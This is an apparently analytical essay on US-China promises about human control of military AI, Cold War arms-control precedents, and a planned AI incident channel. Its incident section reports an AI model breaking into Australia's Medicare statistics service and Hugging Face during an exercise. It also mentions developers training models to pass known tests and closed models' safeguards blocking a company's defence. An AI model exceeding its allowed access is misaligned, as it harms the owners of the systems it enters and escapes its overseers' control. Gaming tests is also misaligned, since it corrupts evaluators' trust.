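The older rule lasted less than two years. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its nuclear ban. The White House said the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns nuclear weapons, so Trump may have dropped the ban only because it was in the same package. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of the prohibitions in general. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though he also ordered a classified annex, which may. Section 1638 survives because a president cannot repeal a statute, but it is a weak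 constraint because Congress wrote that AI "should" not weaken the safeguards and set no penalty.

Trump's memorandum, signed five months before Shenzhen, also affects contracts and training. It requires AI for national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop satisfies that definition, so a contractor could meet the requirement with a weapon that attacks without human approval. Trump also gave officials 120 days to write an AI curriculum for national security staff. They could easily use it to teach officers about the Shenzhen promise, but no public order requires them to.

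In the same document, Trump accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". An American officer who believes the accusation will not expect China to keep the Shenzhen promise, and may see little reason to keep it himself.

There is also a dispute over who decides these limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the memorandum does not settle whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides. Congress has begun to assert a role. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would stop a president from deleting the phrase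 by memorandum, though the Pentagon would still decide what "appropriate" meant.

China has published no equivalent rule on nuclear decisions or autonomous weapons. Its defence white papers place the nuclear missile force directly under the Central Military Commission, but they don't limit what machines may do for the people in command. Xi could turn a promise into a military order faster than an American president could turn one into a law. A secret order might well change Chinese conduct, but it would not reassure Washington.

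A promise can also help one side in an argument among officials. The Autonomous Warfare Command is still forming, and Vincent reports that the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt are issuing its early guidance. A planner there who wanted to require approval for every attack could cite the president's agreement with Xi. A colleague who disagreed would probably reply that the agreement covers only "major" actions.

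### Promising what one would do anyway

Governments keep most of their agreements, and some scholars have concluded that cooperation needs little enforcement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance is high because states mostly make promises that require little change. It compares the scholars' conclusion to that of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts few mistakes at the next concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces.

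"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" defines the depth of an agreement as how much it changes what states would have done without it. In the paper's model, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they had no treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper. The paper's real examples of shallow agreements include the SALT II arms control treaty, which would have let the superpowers' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent.

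They admit a difficulty with their argument, which is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. They also found a few deep arms agreements with little enforcement, though these came as the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing. They were writing about treaties, and a promise with no legal force and no penalty should, if anything, be shallower.

The Lima sentence closely fits that description. An American president who let software order a nuclear launch would be giving up his own authority, and the Communist Party would lose its command of the army at the most dangerous moment. If neither country automates that decision in the next ten years, the Lima sentence will be only a small part of the reason.

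A promise that is not binding may still be useful. An American planner who suspected China of automating its launch decisions could argue for doing the same, and the promise makes that suspicion a little harder to sustain. The promise could also become more demanding without any change in its wording. If faster missiles cut a president's time to decide from minutes to seconds, automation would become more attractive, and the promise would then forbid something a government wanted to do.

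In fast conventional combat, by contrast, speed and jamming already give both armed forces reasons to delegate decisions to machines. A promise that covered "any military decisions" could therefore be deep, while one that only requires a person to start the war would require neither side to give up anything. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, both governments will gradually adopt whichever reading fits the weapons they are already buying. Holding them to the deeper reading would require a penalty, and none exists. If China fielded weapons that attack on their own, the natural American response would be to field them too, which the Pentagon may want to do in any case.

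The promise is most likely to change conduct where delegating decisions to AI brings only a modest advantage and officers disagree about it. Reviewing lists of buildings to target is a good candidate, because a commander who gives reviewers more time loses some speed but makes fewer mistakes. A president could order longer reviews without putting any ship at greater risk.

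## How earlier promises between rival powers fared

Six past promises between rival powers only partly support the idea that a promise matters most where breaking it brings only a modest advantage. Two were binding agreements and four were political commitments. The most recent is the closest precedent for Shenzhen, because Xi himself made it to an American president.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

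In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each pledged to stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet government stopped first, at the end of March, and its unilateral halt put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Dwight Eisenhower suspended American tests from 31 October, on the understanding that Moscow would refrain too.

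The pause in nuclear testing was not binding. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume tests, though it would give notice first.

Each side could detect a large atmospheric explosion from its fallout and shock waves, but neither could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the talks stuck on inspections. In March 1961 the Western governments offered to accept as few as 12 inspections in each nuclear country instead of 20, and 19 control posts on Soviet soil instead of 21, according to the Australian prime minister (Menzies, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*). The negotiators still did not agree.

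All three governments stopped testing for nearly three years, although American scientists secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields that their government did not count as tests. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and set off more than 50 in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

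The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) attributes the resumption of nuclear testing to the crisis over Berlin, where the Wall went up in August 1961, and to pressure from the nuclear weapons establishments, which had wanted to resume from the start. But a Soviet series of that size takes months to prepare, so the planning had probably begun while the diplomats were still talking. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, however, found no strong lobbying from Britain's military or atomic scientists.

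The Soviet Union left the moratorium on nuclear tests openly rather than cheating in secret, and it had the advantage of being ready to test when it left. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*, a list of documents from that month. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but still allowed underground tests.

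The United States did not match a later Soviet halt to nuclear testing. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes how Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing in August 1985 and invited Ronald Reagan to join him. Gorbachev told Washington only a day before he told the public, and American officials concluded that the halt was a propaganda stunt. Still, his persistence probably helped revive talks on testing. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss such steps privately before announcing them.

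### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, and to destroy any they have. The convention has bound its members under international law since 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members almost no means of checking on one another. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites are little help, since a factory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons.

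The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

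Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons and ran little risk of being caught violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections could have helped to disprove. The convention does not explain much of American conduct either, because Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons three years before it existed.

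In 1998 President Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, jointly called for a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with a "practical and effective compliance mechanism" (White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998). The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments promised that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by pointing weapons. They also promised to give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

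The agreement was binding, but it did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they sailed. Checking compliance was easy because a crew knows at once when another ship nearly rams theirs. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints.

Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact had broken off.

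The agreement lasted mainly because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident, and following the rules would not have weakened either one in a war. A captain who broke them could also expect the same treatment from the other side.

The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China was more limited. It provided for meetings on safety at sea and in the air but set no comparable rules for captains and pilots. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. After three years of meetings, the two sides still had not agreed on how far apart to stay, though better rules might not have prevented the collision.

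### The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said the United States would act whether or not Moscow responded. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

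The cuts were not binding. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, but Washington was not ready for one.

Neither side could properly check the promised cuts either. That October, officials discussed ways of tracking them, but the two governments never exchanged full numbers. They shared only percentages, and stopped doing even that after the war in Kosovo in 1999. They also disagreed about the promise to put some weapons in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons, while the Russians took it to mean any store under the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases.

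Both sides nevertheless made very large cuts. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. The United States finished carrying out its promises in 2003, five years late. Russia declared in 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound, but it seems to have kept cutting and finished two or three years later. In 2018 its Foreign Ministry called the promises "fully relevant" again. Sokov and Potter judge the cuts a success and put the total at 25,000 weapons or more. The NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, puts the number withdrawn at perhaps 17,000. Such a wide gap is unsurprising, because no outsider could count the weapons.

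The cuts worked because both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons. During the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Soviet leaders were worried too, because an armed opposition group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons. Money also mattered, as a Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. The US Navy already wanted nuclear missiles off its surface ships. According to Bidgood and Revill, many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush was sincere and needed convincing before they would support a positive reply. It must have helped that Bush was giving up weapons before he got anything in return.

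### The 1998 pledge not to target each other

On 27 June 1998 Clinton and Jiang announced in Beijing that their countries would not target the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at each other. China had wanted the United States to promise in return never to use nuclear weapons first. Washington refused, and China accepted the narrower pledge.

The US-China pledge not to target nuclear missiles at each other was a political commitment that neither side could check, because target settings are data in a computer. Under a similar American pledge to Russia in 1994, Trident and Peacekeeper missiles carried no target data and the older Minuteman III missiles pointed at the open ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Crews could restore the real targets in seconds to minutes.

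Even the wording was unclear. At a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998), a reporter asked whether "under their respective control" excluded American weapons at NATO bases in Europe. Berger replied that it meant all missiles under US control and that he would "rather not get into that more specifically". When someone asked again, he offered to talk about it later.

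In a statement issued by the White House (2022) in January 2022, the five main nuclear powers, including the United States and China, reaffirmed that they were not targeting one another. No outsider knows what either country did with its targeting settings, and nobody has shown publicly that either one kept or broke the pledge.

The 1998 pledge by the United States and China not to target nuclear missiles at each other would have required little of either country. An American official admitted beforehand that it would "not have a lot of military significance", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 16 June, 1998* (1998). China then had about 18 missiles that could reach the United States, and normally kept them without warheads or fuel. Its forces are now very different. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, probably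 so that it could fire after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land (Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025)). Such missiles must be able to load targets very quickly, so the targets they are set to at any given moment are even less informative.

Human control of AI raises the same difficulty. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be identical except for one setting, and an inspector who checked that setting could not tell whether it was changed the next day. In both cases, officials also announced the promise before they could explain what its main phrase meant.

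The comparison fails in wartime. A country about to fight a nuclear war would retarget its missiles, and the old promise would have delayed it by a few minutes. A promise to keep people in military decisions would slow an army every day of a long conventional war, so the army would be much more tempted to drop it. An army can also switch off the approval step in a moment, but if it has let its reviewers go, it needs months to train new ones. A large staff of trained reviewers is therefore better evidence that a country intends to keep the promise than any system setting.

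In peacetime, human control could be worth more than detargeting. The 1998 detargeting pledge could not rule out an accidental launch, because a target setting affects only where a missile lands. Clinton nevertheless claimed that the pledge would "completely eliminate the prospect ever of any kind of accidental launch", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). Requiring human approval affects whether a weapon fires at all, which could matter a good deal if an armed drone on patrol mistook a fishing boat for a threat.

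### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

At a joint White House news conference on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Xi said in his own remarks that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property or knowingly support it. The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records both statements, so nobody had to rely on one side's account.

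The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Hackers had recently stolen the records of about 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and another such theft would not have broken the pledge. It also covered only what the governments did or knowingly supported. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all of China's 1.3 billion people.

The agreement created no legal duty, but the two governments set up a dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how quickly and how well each answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" Obama said. An order he had signed in April also let him impose sanctions on hackers and on companies that profited from them, and by late August officials were preparing to use it against Chinese targets.

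Outsiders could partly answer that question, because private security companies work inside the networks that hackers break into. One of them, the American company FireEye, reviewed its records for *Redline Drawn* (2016) and identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 hit networks in the United States and 80 hit networks elsewhere.

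FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a drop of over 90 percent, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, and found 13 that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

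FireEye's figures covered only part of the world's networks, mostly its customers'. The blog emptywheel objected that the company did not show which kinds of target accounted for the decline, and that the recent numbers might rise as victims discovered old break-ins. But FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline, because it sold protection against such hackers. That summer it cut its revenue forecast for the year by more than $60 million, partly because clean-up jobs had become shorter and smaller.

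The timing is a bigger reason to doubt that the pledge caused the decline. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke, so something else must have started it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly arranged to avoid embarrassment, but the trend was well under way by then.

American pressure is one possible cause of the decline in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such case against a foreign government's personnel, and the decline began almost at once. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it could explain why Xi made a public promise in September 2015, and perhaps why hacking stayed low afterwards. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, counted it among several causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic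 Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

Xi's reforms also fit much of the timing. His campaign against corruption, which began soon after he took power in late 2012, made it riskier for officers to use military computers and hackers for private profit. In February 2014 he took charge of internet security, and at the end of 2015 he put the military's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force. A leader who already wanted to control his hackers could promise Obama restraint without giving up much.

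The third explanation is that the hackers became harder to catch. One group replaced its favourite tools after a security company exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were built to avoid detection. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated". But FireEye found no coordinated change of methods across the groups. One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States while still breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Stealth alone would not explain why a group spared American organisations in particular, but either pressure from Washington or the pledge would.

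The continuing break-ins show how hard it was to prove a violation. One group spent months inside an American technology company and collected data on navigation software, apparently to send it out. Such software can guide a missile or improve a commercial product. The pledge prohibited stealing it for commercial use but not for military use, and FireEye could not see who used the data. In June 2016 a senior American official said only that the government was "still doing an assessment".

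American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed, or had never fully stopped. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still breaking into companies' networks for commercial gain. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he also said attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a years-long hacking campaign that reached dozens of companies through the firms that managed their computers. It linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency. Members of Trump's cabinet said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge, and China denied the charges.

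The Trade Representative's finding supported the case for new tariffs, so the administration had a motive to reach it. But Joyce's agency and the prosecutors reached similar conclusions, and the charges described specific victims. If they are right, the earlier fall partly reflected a shift from military units that were easy to spot to a more careful spy agency.

The pledge probably helped sustain, for perhaps two years, a decline in intrusions that American pressure and Xi's reforms had begun. China may then have stopped honoring it because it no longer gained anything by doing so. In 2015 Xi could avoid sanctions by promising restraint, but by 2018 Trump was imposing tariffs anyway. The tariffs can't fully explain the change, since some of the renewed intrusions came before them.

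Unlike with the cyber pledge, Xi has not repeated the Shenzhen promise in public, security companies cannot count breaches of it, and Washington has not threatened to punish any. The cyber pledge at least distinguished theft for business from theft for security, though the distinction was hard to apply.

### Which explanation fits best

| Promise | Binding | Could the other side see a breach? | Did both sides want to keep it? | Penalty for a breach | Result |
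|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | No | Large tests only | Less and less | The rival would test too | The Soviet Union ended it openly after nearly three years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Hardly | The Soviet Union did not | Almost none | Secret Soviet breach on a huge scale |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Similar treatment from the rival | Mostly kept |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | No | In part | Yes | None stated | Mostly kept, but late |
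| Non-targeting, 1998 | No | No | Yes, in peacetime | None | Unknown |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | No | Often, after a delay | China only in part | Sanctions | Large fall, then renewed theft |

Whether a promise was legally binding explains the least about whether it was kept. The Soviet Union broke a binding convention for nearly two decades, yet it and later Russia carried out most of the non-binding cuts promised in 1991. Legal status may still have helped at sea, but the navies also had precise rules to argue over, and the two effects are hard to separate.

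How easily a breach can be seen seems to affect how a promise fails more than whether it fails. Moscow could not resume large nuclear tests unnoticed, so it announced them, and the United States was testing again two weeks later. Moscow hid a biological weapons programme until a scientist defected. A government would much rather face an open breach than a hidden one, because it can respond.

Shared interest fits the outcomes best, since both promises that clearly lasted committed the two sides to things they already wanted. The same pattern would appear if governments mostly promise what they would do anyway. But interests are easy to judge in hindsight. In 1959 an observer could have argued sensibly that both superpowers wanted to stop testing, while historians who know that the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 will find signs that it did not.

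Of the six cases, the cyber case had the clearest credible threat. It is also the only one in which a government may have given up something valuable because a rival demanded it. But the effect seems to have faded within a few years, and the decline had begun before the threat came.

Six cases can't settle the matter. Four possible causes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The result of the 1998 pledge is unknown, which leaves five. The cases are also famous ones chosen for their variety, and some had unusual causes, such as the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991, which negotiators can't reproduce. Secrecy distorts the record too. Without Pasechnik and other defectors, the biological convention might have seemed successful for much longer. Bidgood and Revill similarly warn about drawing general conclusions from their own three cases.

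Whether a promise of human control would hold depends largely on the weapon. Both countries want to avoid a nuclear launch that no leader ordered, so a promise to prevent one resembles the rules at sea, although compliance is far harder to observe. With drone swarms, each country may want the other to keep humans in control while staying free not to do so itself. A breach could stay hidden until a war, and the country that had kept its promise would then have to catch up while fighting.

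## The dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue between officials about AI and a channel through which either government can tell the other about an AI incident. Both are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. They might stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but they would not reveal a hidden breach of the Shenzhen promise.

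### What the two governments set up

The agreed text gives the dialogue one task, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and does not explain how the channel works. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The original American proposal was narrower. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Bessent's team suggested notices about incidents related to national security, a condition the agreed text leaves out.

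In his speech of 10 November, Bessent went further, saying he wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to compare testing methods and discuss human judgment. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that China's public summary mentions neither, so for now they are American hopes. Comparing tests would also be awkward, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

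China's commerce ministry counts the New York meeting of 20 September as the dialogue's first session and places it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This placement may help the dialogue last, because any administration will need people who can negotiate tariffs with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of the Geneva talks mainly to how the American side had staffed them. The drawback is a loss of expertise. In Geneva, China's science, industry and internet regulators had supported its diplomats, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

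### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised another exchange in November, but EconoTimes found no separate date for it two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If that conversation was the promised exchange, the presidents held it themselves, and it produced unspecified guardrails and the unwritten promise on military decisions.

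By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials, a list of participants or a result. More than two weeks have passed since Shenzhen, and both governments published accounts of the Geneva talks in 2024, so probably either no separate session took place or it produced nothing that either side wanted to publicise. A quiet meeting is still possible, since the commerce ministry waited four days before mentioning the one in New York. There is also no public sign that the channel is working yet.

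### One alert, step by step

| Step | What has to happen | What the governments have not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A developer or agency notices that a model has done something it should not have | What counts as an incident and how serious it must be |
| Report | The developer tells its government | Which office, how soon, and whether it must |
| Decision | Officials choose whether to warn the rival | Who decides, and by when |
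| Contact | Someone on the other side receives the message | Who staffs the channel, and at what hours |
| Technical facts | Engineers compare what they know | What they may share |
| Action | Each side stops the model, repairs its systems or calms its forces | Whether the warned side must reply, and who reviews the case |

The second step could take the longest. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, not to Washington. They have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a quiet break-in would seldom pose one. China's November 2025 rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could therefore know about it well before the White House.

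Bessent's phrase about a government's own models is also hard to apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download a Chinese one and run it in a third country. If that copy attacks an American hospital, the model's developer may never hear of the attack, and Beijing could reasonably deny that the incident was China's to report.

A message can also reach the right government but not the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Aides brought Yeltsin the case from which he could order a nuclear strike.

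### If the server had been Chinese

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients, EconoTimes reported. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had instead entered a health database run by the Chinese government, technicians in Beijing would have seen an intruder working at great speed from American servers.

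A warning that was any use to them would have had to contain:

- when the model got in, from which internet addresses, and which systems it reached;
- how it got in, so that the defenders could close the gap;
- what it copied, changed or left behind;
- whether the developer had stopped it, and whether any copy was still running;
- a statement that no official had ordered the intrusion, with the name of someone to call.

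Nearly all of this information reveals something sensitive. The dates show how long the developer took to notice. The method may depend on a software flaw that American intelligence agencies would rather keep secret for their own use. China would also learn that an American company had a model, perhaps an unreleased one, that could break into government systems, and that the company had failed to contain it.

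The statement that nobody ordered the intrusion is the hardest part to believe, because a spy agency that had been caught would say the same thing, which is Aumann's objection to cheap talk again. The technical details make the statement more believable, because a spy agency would not normally tell the victim how to lock it out. They are a costly signal in Fearon's sense, though an agency with two ways into a network might reveal one to protect the other.

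Some of the people who need a warning work for companies. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download. A channel that reached only the two governments would have done little for its team. Roytburg reported that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, and it then used an open model from China.

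### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the next year. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone because written messages give each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour so that both capitals knew the line was working and staffed.

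In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. An AI alert would have much the same purpose, but Soviet ships nearby could see for themselves what Johnson was describing.

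The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are a better model for routine notices. Staff are on duty day and night in both capitals and exchange messages in fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it test-launches a long-range missile. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with Washington in 2023 but said it would keep giving this notice. In 2013 the two governments added cyber incidents to the centres' work. They had been using the link for 25 years by then, so they did not have to negotiate who would answer messages.

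The record with China is worse. After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, American officials telephoned their Chinese contacts and nobody answered for hours, perhaps partly because of confusion. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

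### Why Beijing has distrusted crisis lines

Most American proposals for crisis lines have concerned ships and aircraft close to China. Chinese officials tend to think that such lines make American patrols safer and therefore more frequent. If American captains are cautious because they fear a collision, a good hotline makes them somewhat less cautious. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away.

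Beijing also uses contact as a reward. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only at the Woodside summit 15 months later. A Chinese officer who answers the phone may also lack the authority to say anything until the Party's leaders have decided on a position, which can take longer than the crisis allows.

The first objection has less force with AI, which doesn't involve American patrols along the Chinese coast. American developers also have the strongest hacking models, so China would probably receive more warnings than it sent, at least at first. The other two objections still apply. An official in He Lifeng's office who received an alert on a Saturday morning (still Friday evening in San Francisco) would have to find someone senior enough to answer it.

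### When it pays to give a warning

A government that discovers such an intrusion by one of its own country's models can warn the rival or keep quiet. Suppose that if it keeps quiet, the rival finds the intrusion with probability *q* and then mistakes it for an attack with probability *m*. If it gives a warning, the rival certainly knows of the intrusion, but mistakes it for an attack with a lower probability, *w*. A mistaken response does the government harm *L*, and the warning itself does it harm *C* through lost secrets and blame. The expected harm is then *qmL* from silence and *wL* + *C* from a warning, so a warning is better if *qm* − *w* is greater than *C*/*L*.

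Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 50 percent and *w* is 5 percent. A government that thinks discovery is 80 percent likely should warn as long as it would lose less than 35 percent of *L* by doing so. If discovery is 20 percent likely, the limit falls to 5 percent, and at 10 percent a warning is never worth it. By this reasoning, the channel would mostly carry news that the rival was about to learn anyway. Those warnings could still prevent a great deal of harm, because they may arrive a few hours earlier, before someone orders a response.

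Governments have often behaved this way. The Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. China told the United States in advance when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, a launch that American satellites would have seen within seconds. A quiet intrusion by an AI model is much easier to miss than a radiation leak or a missile launch.

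A country that warns the other about an incident also takes a risk. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, recommends talking to the Chinese because it reveals their failures and vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. She may well be right, but a Chinese official who reads this has a good reason to report nothing. An alert from Beijing could also give Bessent evidence for his claim that Chinese models are "dangerous", and perhaps grounds for further export controls.

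The calculation leaves out how a government's handling of one incident affects later ones. A government that warns the other now may get a warning in return later, and if it is caught hiding an incident, the other will be less likely to believe its next denial. Both effects favour reporting, but only if the two governments expect the channel to survive the next dispute over Taiwan or chips.

### Proposals and the doubts about them

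*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for such a line soon after the Geneva talks, using the Cold War as its model. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for regular communication between Washington and Beijing. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict. Such a system would help if cables failed, but equipment was not the problem in 2001 or 2023. Regular communication is the better remedy, because an official who already handles a routine message every week is more likely to pick up in an emergency.

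Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would fill most of the gaps in the table above. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices and review each incident afterwards, with technical officials and companies taking part. They model it on the 1998 maritime agreement, and think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Still, calls went unanswered in 2001 despite that agreement, and China cancelled its meetings, among others, in 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting more modestly, with technical facts that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. That would lower *C*, though the facts needed to prove that an incident was an accident are often sensitive.

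The most detailed proposal for military AI is Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper calls on the presidents to reaffirm the Lima understanding and have experts work out how to apply it. It also calls for talks on conventional weapons, to settle questions such as what happens when one country's autonomous ship rams the other's or an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. The two militaries could put the answers in their planned memorandum on crisis communication.

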